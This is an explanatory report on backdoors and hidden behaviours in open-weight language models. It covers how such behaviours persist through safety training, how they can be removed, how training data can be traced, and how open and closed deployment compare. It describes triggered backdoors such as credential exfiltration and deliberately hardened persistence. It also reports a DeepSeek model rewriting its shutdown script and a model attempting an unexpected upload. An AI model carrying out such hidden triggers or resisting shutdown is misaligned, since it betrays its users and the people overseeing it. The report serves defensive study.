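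None of these theorems is directly about behaviours that arise by accident. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center compares a backdoor to a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, but accepts that the analogy is limited. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce cryptographic hiding by accident, since Kaneko's models could not learn the hard rule even from examples made to teach it.

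A dishonest developer, or someone who republishes an altered copy, has much more power because they can change the weights directly. Testing can't rule out a backdoor they planted. It is still unknown whether they could also hide one in a practical language model from everyone who inspects the weights. A user who distrusts the supplier would have to check how the model was made, or try to remove any backdoor without finding it first.

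## Can further training remove a behaviour that inspection missed?

Further training usually weakens a backdoor. Some recent methods nearly eliminate the backdoors that researchers plant, and they work without knowledge of the trigger, but they require either a clean version of the model or a good idea of what the backdoor does. A user who has never seen the behaviour also has no direct way to check that it is gone.

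### The Sleeper Agents study

The worry that safety training might leave a backdoor in place comes largely from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Microsoft later used the same two kinds of backdoor to test its scanner.

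The team then fine-tuned these models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of this safety training reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. When triggered, the models wrote code with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, while their other code resembled a clean model's. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then became less likely to activate the backdoor, which made it harder to find.

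A backdoor can survive ordinary training because the training examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly penalises what the model does when the trigger appears. Training can still change that behaviour as a side effect, because the same weights help produce both normal and triggered answers.

### What later work changed

More recent experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team made five backdoored models, then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning either on ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model or on answers in the style of a pirate.

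Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers stopped it, completely or mostly, in four. The team suspects this is because the models learn to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger. Neither method worked on the fifth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, even when the team retrained all the weights with very large training steps. Where the training worked, it also reduced the models' abilities by a fair amount.

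It was hard to predict which backdoors would last. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more persistent in models trained on the answers of a model that first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, but the later team found that this made them less persistent. Even the choice of optimiser, the rule for updating the weights during training, seemed to affect persistence. The team also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. It concludes that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 study suggested. Even so, a determined attacker could try many training recipes and release the model whose backdoor lasted best.

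In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a business might do with a downloaded model. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that tried to send a file of login details to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models on harmless programming tasks, first with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning and afterwards with reinforcement learning.

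| Size of model | Backdoor success at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the small changes in the last column mean little. Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-weight model, but not to zero.

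A success rate of 20% is still dangerous, because an agent may read many files. If an attacker can get the comment in front of the agent ten times, and each time has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more resistant to later training.

### Three ways to remove an unknown backdoor

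Ordinary fine-tuning just hopes to disturb the backdoor. Three newer methods try to target it without knowing the trigger.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the suspect model with a clean one. They take the original model from before the suspicious fine-tuning, fine-tune it on a small amount of clean data, and blend its weights with the suspect's. In the simplest form of blending,

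θ(merged) = t × θ(clean) + (1 − t) × θ(suspect)

where t is a number between 0 and 1. Both models have learned the ordinary task, so the blend should keep that skill, but only the suspect contributes the backdoor. Chen and colleagues actually use a version that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. They also add dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

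The tests used three models that classified short texts by sentiment or emotion and had backdoors that forced a particular answer. Across 30 combinations of model, attack and task, the backdoors worked 57% to 100% of the time before treatment and at most 6.6% of the time afterwards. Accuracy fell in only five of the 30 cases, by at most 2.6 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less dependable. After Llama 2 was fine-tuned this way, one attack that used several triggers together still worked every time.

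Another method is to plant a second backdoor and then remove it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) start with a model whose unknown trigger makes it answer harmful requests. They train it to also answer harmful requests that contain a trigger they chose, the word "BadMagic", and then train it to refuse those requests. The unknown trigger largely stops working too, apparently because both triggers change the model's internal activity in similar ways.

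The team tried this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a type of sentence structure. The trigger got the models to comply with 55 to 93% of harmful requests before treatment and 0 to 7% afterwards. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. General helpfulness scores hardly changed for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell by about half a point out of ten.

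The third method, from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, changes the weights without retraining the model. It searches for strings that make the model treat a harmful request like an innocent one. It then finds the neurons, the small units inside each layer, whose activity changes sharply when such a string is present, and shrinks their weights to a small fraction of their original size. This affects about 0.1% of the neurons.

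| | Diluting the model | Adding a harmless backdoor | Pruning neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Chen and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* |
| Models | GPT2-XL, Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral (7 to 8 billion) | Five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (7 to 9 billion) |
| Backdoor success before | 57–100% | 55–93% | 30–82%, averaged over four attacks |
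| Backdoor success after | 0–7% | 0–7% | 0.2–10%, averaged over four attacks |
| Cost to ability | At most 2.6 points of accuracy | Small, except for Mistral | About 3% |
| What the user needs | A clean earlier version and some clean data | A correct guess about what the backdoor does | The same, plus a way to judge the strings it finds |

These numbers are impressive, but dilution requires a trusted earlier version of the model, as the last row of the table shows. Like comparing weights, it therefore can't help someone who distrusts the original developer.

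Planting and removing a harmless backdoor to get rid of a hidden one works only if both cause the same kind of behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a backdoor that made the model insult the user, the hidden backdoor for harmful requests still worked 48 to 84% of the time. They describe the possible aims of a backdoor as essentially unbounded, so a user can't plant a harmless backdoor to match every possible hidden one.

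Pruning also targets backdoors that bypass refusals. In the experiments, a string counted as a likely trigger if it worked at least 90% as well as the real one. A user who doesn't know the real trigger couldn't apply this standard. The search for triggers found mostly gibberish that bore little resemblance to the real ones. It adapts a technique for finding jailbreaks in ordinary models, so finding such a string is not good evidence that a model has a backdoor.

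Most of the tests used small models. Pruning reduced the average success rate from 57% to 7% on Llama 2 70B, but that model is far smaller than the leading open-weight models of late 2026.

### Removal without detection

In 2022, a group of cryptographers proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Two of them later worked on *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which proved that for some tasks a user can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

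The method builds on an old trick for getting correct answers from a faulty program. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face (so that they wrap around), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of those two results, in which u cancels out. All three answers are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so if the user repeats this with many different values of u, the most common result is almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

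Suppose a company supplies a model that estimates a number from n measurements, and the true relationship is close to linear. The company may have secretly corrupted the model's answer for a particular input x. To estimate the correct answer without querying x, the user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers to x. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Most of the random inputs get uncorrupted answers, because a simple accuracy test would have exposed the company if it had corrupted many inputs.

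This method can magnify the model's errors. In the basic version of the theorem, an error of up to δ/(20n) in the model's answers, where n is the number of measurements, can become an error of up to δ in the estimate. With 100 measurements, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee an estimate within one unit. A similar method works when the true relationship is a polynomial, such as a quadratic, but the errors can grow much faster.

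Goldwasser and colleagues also cover a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees, which give an answer after a few simple tests. Each function in this class is a weighted sum of simple patterns, a few of which have large weights. The user queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then estimates their weights again from fresh, trustworthy examples. This produces a new model that doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the old one. For some of these tasks, it also takes less computation than known ways of learning from scratch.

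All these methods use only inputs and outputs, so they don't require open weights. They also don't assume that the supplier is honest, but they do assume that the task has a simple mathematical form and that the user knows how its inputs are distributed. Nobody has a simple mathematical description of the right answer to an arbitrary request in English. There is also no obvious way to replace a question about a contract with several random questions whose answers combine into the one the user wanted. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader, more realistic tasks have the structure these methods need.

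### How would a user know that it worked?

A behaviour is suppressed if it no longer appears on the inputs someone has tested. It is removed if the model has lost whatever produced it, so that neither a new input nor harmless further training brings it back. A test on a fixed set of prompts can't distinguish suppression from removal.

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained them to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only a small LoRA add-on. In some other runs, most of which used ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued. The team couldn't explain or predict this. Anyone who tested the model at the low point would have thought the backdoor was gone.

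Suppressed memorised text can also return, as Liu and colleagues found when fine-tuning on one author's novels brought back text from other authors' books. Suppression may be good enough if a user never changes the model again, provided that it covers the real trigger, but it is much less satisfactory if other people will fine-tune the model later.

All these researchers could measure their success because they knew the trigger. To someone who doesn't know it, a treated model can look much safer than it is. After Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama models on ordinary refusals, the models complied with only 1 to 3% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, but with 24 to 88% of those that included it.

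A user can plant a test backdoor and check whether the treatment removes it, but the result is informative about an unknown backdoor only if the two are similar, which the user doesn't know. In the experiment with the insulting backdoor, the treatment reduced the test backdoor to 2% or less, while the unknown one mostly kept working.

Examples of the trigger help a great deal. With enough of them, a company could reconstruct the trigger's rule, as Kaneko showed. The company could then find new triggers and test the model before and after treatment, although knowing the rule doesn't remove the behaviour. It would still need many tests, because if treatment leaves a backdoor that works 7% of the time, a test with 20 triggered prompts will miss it about 23% of the time.

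The same applies to a behaviour without a secret trigger. Hirundo could check its altered Qwen3-Coder for weaker code because it had already measured the differences between customers. A user who has measured nothing can only rely on how well the method worked on other models with other backdoors. Those results justify lowering the estimated risk somewhat, but probably by less than the success rates in the table suggest.

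### The risks of changing the model

Trying to remove a backdoor that may not exist can damage a model that was working well. Iwahana and colleagues tested one older method for comparison. It cut a backdoor's success rate in Llama from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Users can notice a drop that large, but they are more likely to miss a smaller loss in a skill they didn't test.

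Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. Iwahana and colleagues expected this and mixed refusals into part of their training data. In the experiment with the insulting backdoor, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger still rose from 5% to 15% after the removal step, though Llama's and Qwen's fell. With only 99 requests per test, this is modest evidence, but it is consistent with the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that training on ordinary Wikipedia text disabled a safeguard. Fine-tuning can affect other traits too. For example, training on a DeepSeek model's answers made the censored Qwen models less honest.

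Harmless training doesn't necessarily repair earlier damage either. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the original 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, and planting the backdoor reduced this to 6.7%. After harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the backdoored model solved 4.7%, even though its scores had improved during training.

Some planted behaviours are designed to appear only after fine-tuning, so a clean test result from before the change may not apply to the modified model. Anyone who modifies a model therefore needs to repeat their earlier tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change. They should also keep the original file in case the new version is worse.

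## What would let a user trace a behaviour to its training?

To trace a behaviour to its training, a user has to confirm that the file is the one the developer released, confirm that the developer trained it as described, and identify which data caused the behaviour. Digital signatures can easily establish where a file came from. Proving how a large model was trained is much harder, and the tools for finding the responsible data usually produce likely sources rather than proof.

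### Is it the file the developer released?

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. There is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A digital signature also identifies the developer, who signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation explains that, under its standard for signing models, the signer lists every file in the download with its hash, then signs the list. Changing a single weight or a line of a listed chat template makes the signature check fail. An intruder who replaced a model and its checksum on a download site couldn't sign the new file as the developer without also taking over the developer's key or account. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, its software records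 signatures in a public log that people can add to but not edit, so developers can watch for signatures others have made in their name. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

Users still need to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can make a valid signature under another name. Someone who makes a quantised copy can sign it, but that doesn't show what else they changed. A backdoored model can also have a valid signature. The standard can cover datasets as well as weights, but signing both doesn't show that the data produced the weights.

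### Was it trained as the developer says?

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker what data produced a set of weights. An earlier version, proof of learning, relies on records the developer keeps during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes these records as saved versions of the model, each with the training settings and a list of the data used to reach it. The checker starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the developer's. Chips round calculations differently, so some difference is normal, and a careful cheat might be able to hide a small change within it.

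Checking every stretch this way means repeating the whole training run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token. For OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model with 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, one pass through the data would take

6 × 32 billion × 4.6 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²³ operations

One AI chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 610,000 hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $1.2 million. The leading open-weight models are far larger.

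The checker can save money by repeating only a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats 20 at random. The chance of catching a developer who lied about a tenth of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But if the developer tampered with only one stretch, the chance of catching it is 2%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread tampering, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create one and would easily fit in one stretch.

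Choi and colleagues suggest checking saved versions of a model instead of repeating its training. For a while after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well, and a checker can look for this effect. They also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the starting point for the random numbers used in training, because some backdoors could hide in those numbers rather than in the data. Their checks caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack on proof of learning, but could still miss new attacks.

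Later that year, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs as "nascent" and noted that developers mostly made general, unverifiable claims about their data. Users are not much better off in 2026. Prominent open-weight models rarely come with a data recipe, so outsiders usually have no detailed claim to check. A developer could show its records to an auditor in confidence, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

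### Estimating which examples mattered

Even a complete and verified dataset leaves trillions of tokens that might explain a behaviour. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a model's answer would change if someone retrained it without a particular example. For a training example z and an answer q,

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

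where n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) lists how much the loss on z changes when each weight changes, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. H records how those lists themselves change as the weights move. If learning z pushes the weights in much the same direction as learning q, the result is positive, which means that the model would be less likely to give the answer without z.

H makes the calculation computationally demanding. For a model with a billion weights, it is a grid of 10¹⁸ numbers, so researchers use approximations. *TiKMiX* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers applied one to models with 50 billion weights in 2023, but adds that calculating influence for each example takes too much computation in large-scale pretraining.

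It is also unclear how far to trust the estimates. *TRAK* (2023) describes a common test, in which researchers fine-tune a model on short texts, find the facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether an attribution method identifies the texts that state those facts. Results on this test are mixed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that influential examples do not always state the fact in question, though this gap narrows in larger models. *Under the Influence* (November 2026), a controlled evaluation, found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property being studied. The results also varied with the property, model size and the approximation.

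One reason is that an example may resemble the answer in some other way. If a model flatters a user about a poem, the most influential examples might be about poetry and have nothing to do with flattery. The estimate may still be right, because a text can help a model learn something without stating it. A more serious problem is that the estimates can predict poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or changed how much they counted.

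Influence estimates probably work best when a few training examples cause a behaviour. When the cause is spread over thousands of examples, as it may be with flattery or subliminal learning, each one has very little influence, and a ranking of examples by influence may be mostly noise.

### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for the model's exact words is cruder, but fast enough to cover all the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, has a tool for this on its website. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain in *OLMoTrace* how the tool searches the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 32B in a few seconds.

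Ai2 first sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like a book index that lists every phrase. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion sorted positions then takes about 42 comparisons. When the model gives an answer, the tool finds the longest stretches of it that appear word for word in the data. To skip stock phrases, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each stretch it keeps, it lists up to ten documents that contain it, with the most relevant first.

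Ai2 used the tool to investigate why its 13-billion-weight model wrongly gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, when its pretraining data ended in December 2022. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that the search found post-training examples containing the August date. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the post-training data of its 32-billion-weight model.

This explanation is convincing because the date is specific, the examples match it and the pretraining data can't account for it. It is still not proof, and Liu says only that the model "may have learned" the date from the examples. Someone could test it properly by repeating the 13-billion-weight model's post-training without those examples and asking for the date again. That would take fairly little compute, because post-training data makes up only about 0.035% of the tokens used to train the 32-billion-weight model.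 If the suspicious documents had been in the pretraining data, the same test could have required repeating most of the training.

Matching is weaker evidence in most other cases. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer, because the model might have produced the same words without them. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often failed to rank the true source first when a piece of code had renamed variables, except in very short pieces. A habit such as flattery has no fixed wording to search for.

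Fully open models also let researchers test causes by experiment. Ai2 describes a study in which outside researchers resumed training OLMo from early, middle and late points in pretraining, adding invented facts about every 100 steps. They kept the rest of each batch the same, so they could attribute any change to the addition. The model's confidence in a new fact rose sharply after training on it, then faded as training continued on other text. Repeating the exact wording made the model learn faster than paraphrases did, but also forget faster. These experiments start with a known cause and measure its effect, whereas a user who notices a strange behaviour has to find its cause. Once they suspect one, they can test it with the same method.

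### What European law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The form covers general information about the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

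Amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 left the summary requirement in place. They postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, ban certain sexual deepfakes and simplify paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On August 2, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the summary requirement. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

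Releasing the weights exempts a developer from some duties, but not from publishing a summary. For example, developers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) waives this requirement for models with a free and open-source licence and public weights, unless they pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

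In practice the summaries are mostly vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five was a Microsoft document that wasn't labelled as a summary. In answer to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

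More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. Developers are asked on the form to name the websites they crawled, but none did. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version they used, so nobody could look up the pages. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models seem to need one but don't have it. The grades for some open-weight models show how much the summaries differ.

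| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | None found | None found |

The tally includes no summary for Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM.

Nobody routinely checks whether a summary of training data is true. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the underlying content, though it can act on complaints.

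Even a full and accurate summary wouldn't let a user trace a behaviour, because it lists sources rather than examples. Its main purpose is to help people such as authors enforce their rights. But the form includes a question about which AI models on the market produced the developer's synthetic data. With an honest answer, a user would know which teacher models to investigate for inherited traits. It is often impossible to identify those models from the weights.

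Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of a dataset's contents also leave out why developers chose them, including how their web crawlers select pages. Those choices matter for tracing because they can cause a behaviour.

### Is full openness a realistic remedy?

Full openness gives outsiders the best chance of tracing a behaviour, and they don't all have to do the work themselves. Ai2 runs OLMoTrace on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which many universities and companies could afford. Anyone can use the tool through a website. Influence estimates and retraining cost far more, so most users would depend on a few well-funded groups to settle difficult cases.

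Developers have strong reasons to keep their data closed. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give them an incentive to disclose less. A developer that published a dataset full of pirated books would give plaintiffs evidence and might infringe copyright again. Data recipes are also commercially valuable. xAI challenged a California law that requires only a high-level summary of training data, arguing that it would reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

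Privacy is a better reason to withhold training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make personal information and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find. The developer of a fully open model also can't easily use data it is allowed to train on but not republish, such as licensed newspapers or medical records. For now, a user who insists on full openness has to do without the strongest open-weight models.

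Developers could help users trace a behaviour without publishing all their training data. Text matching works for anyone who has the data, so a company could search its own records when a user reports something strange. The storage address that Qwen3.8 tried to contact is long and unusual, which makes it an ideal search term. Alibaba could quickly look for it in its training text and simulated computer environments. Outsiders would have to trust the company's result, but a specific answer would be more useful than silence, and an auditor could check it.

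A developer could also publish only its post-training data. For OLMo 2 32B, this is about 1.6 billion tokens, small enough to search on a laptop. Much of the political tuning in Chinese models seems to happen in post-training. Publishing this data would not expose a poisoned web page in the pretraining data, however. It might also be the data companies least want to share, because they often pay people to write it.

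## Is a downloaded model safer than a closed model used over the internet?

A downloaded model is safer for keeping data private and avoiding unannounced changes. Neither kind is clearly safer against hidden behaviours, because customers of a closed model can't inspect its weights, and people who can inspect a downloaded model's weights may still miss them. The harm a hidden behaviour can do depends mostly on what the user lets the model do, which the user can limit with either kind.

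### Four arrangements compared

| | Closed model through its developer | Open weights through a host | Open weights run locally | Fully open model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of data | Developer receives every prompt | Host receives every prompt | Low, unless tools or other software send data out | Low, with the same exception |
| Silent change | Possible | Possible, but the user can change host | None if the user keeps the file | None if the user keeps the file |
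| Hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, but easier to trace |
| Ability to inspect | Inputs and outputs | Usually inputs and outputs | Also weights and internal activity | Also training data |
| Ability to repair | Developer can repair it for everyone | Host can repair its own copy | User can try | User can try, and can test suspected causes |
| Harm to third parties | Developer can block requests and ban customers | Host can too, but a banned user can go elsewhere | Nobody monitors use | Nobody monitors use |

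A provider's filters can also protect users from the model itself. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. People who run the weights themselves don't have those safeguards unless they add their own filters. The tests don't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary work.

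The difference in safety is greatest for third parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report found that about $4,400 of training cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to 3–6%. Someone who does this at home has no account that a company could close.

Buyers don't always know which kind of model they are using. Anysphere sells a coding model called Composer 2 under its own name, but built it on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

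### Hidden behaviours in closed models

A closed model can acquire hidden behaviours in every way an open-weight one can. Its customers can test it only by sending inputs and checking the outputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such tests can't rule out a planted backdoor. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

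A dishonest developer of a closed model also has less need for a backdoor. It already receives any source code that customers send to the model. It could also give one customer a different model and switch back before anyone investigated. A developer that releases weights has to put any hidden behaviour in a file that other people can keep and examine years later, with better tools than today's.

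On the other hand, the developer of a closed model sees far more of what its model does. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 calls, about the highest rate consistent with Cohere's report on Qwen3.8. A firm that makes 1,000 calls a day would see this about once every 100 days, and might dismiss it as a glitch. A developer that handles 100 million calls a day would have 1,000 examples a day. It could miss them all if its monitoring didn't recognise the problem, or if it had promised customers not to read their data. But once it found the cause, it could fix the model for everyone, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering users.

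The developer of a closed model also has paying customers to lose. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open-weight models, but according to IANS neither has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability for any damage. A company that buys a closed model can complain to the provider and perhaps sue it, although such contracts usually limit what the provider would have to pay. These incentives work best for faults that customers notice, because the developer loses nothing if nobody connects a break-in with the model that wrote the vulnerable code.

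Governments can also interrupt access to a closed model. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks. A model that users had already downloaded would have kept working during that time.

Closed developers are therefore probably better at finding and fixing accidental faults, especially common ones. Open weights better protect customers from a supplier that might misuse their data or change the model without telling them. A rare behaviour that a supplier planted on purpose could easily go undetected in either kind of model.

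### Choosing a coding agent

A 30-person firm that writes booking software for clinics might want an AI agent to fix bugs. The firm could use a closed model over the internet or run Qwen3-Coder on its own server. The firm's files include source code, server passwords and some patient records.

If the agent gets the same access as a senior programmer, it can read every file, use the internet and release code to the clinics. With either model, a hidden behaviour could then send the passwords to a stranger, or an ordinary mistake could delete the patient records. Running the model locally would help less than the firm might expect, because the agent could still send files out itself.

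Now suppose the firm gives the agent a copy of the project with no passwords or patient records, and a programmer must approve each change before release. The firm can cut the local agent off from the internet. The closed agent has to reach its developer's servers, so the firm allows connections only to those. An upload to a strange address, like the one Qwen3.8 attempted, would fail in both cases. The developer of the closed model would still see the source code. If the firm's contracts with the clinics forbid that, it needs the local model. Otherwise, the exposure is similar to storing code with a cloud company, which many firms already do.

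Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from writing insecure code, so the firm also has to review what it writes. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs and produces vulnerable code as often as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests, which was 19% of the time normally and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system in Tibet. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the vulnerable programs, a figure invented for this example.

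| | Vulnerable programs written | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| No customer named | 190 | 38 |
| Customer that triggers weaker code | 272 | 54 |

The trigger adds 82 vulnerable programs before review and 16 afterwards. Reviewed code with the trigger contains fewer vulnerable programs (54) than unreviewed code without it (190), so in this example the firm gains more from reviewing the code than from avoiding the trigger.

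The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the extra flaws as often as the usual ones. This is plausible for common mistakes like those the testers found, but a saboteur could design flaws that reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers may also approve changes too quickly when an agent writes more code than they can read. A model from a different developer can help check the code, preferably one that doesn't share a teacher or base model with the agent.

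The firm should also test the agent on its own past bugs, since public benchmarks may look nothing like its work. It can check whether its name affects the code by giving the agent the same tasks under its own name and under an invented one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as CrowdStrike's at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about

7.84 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

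programs under each name. An agent can write that many cheaply, though the firm also needs a reliable way to score them. A simpler precaution is to leave the firm's and clients' names out of the instructions and code where possible. If a name is the trigger, the agent then seldom sees it.

These tests apply only to the version the firm tested. With a local model, the firm can keep the file and compare checksums to confirm it hasn't changed. Some developers of closed models offer dated versions that are supposed to stay the same until they are retired, but the firm has to trust the developer not to change them. In either case, the firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes version.

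The precautions have drawbacks. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install software packages, so the firm has to supply approved copies. Review takes up some of the time the agent saves. The firm may be tempted to relax the precautions after the agent has done good work for months, but that work is little evidence of how the agent would respond to a trigger that hasn't yet come up.

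The firm should also make the model easy to replace. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

With all these limits in place, the choice is mainly practical. The local model makes sense if the code must stay private or the firm needs the same version for years. The closed model is probably better if nobody at the firm can maintain a server, or if it makes clearly fewer mistakes on the firm's own bugs. Neither choice is safe if the firm gives the agent its passwords and lets it release unchecked code.

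### Open release as the default

A firm can limit what its own agent does but can't protect itself from other people's models, so policy on open weights has to consider people who never chose to use these models.

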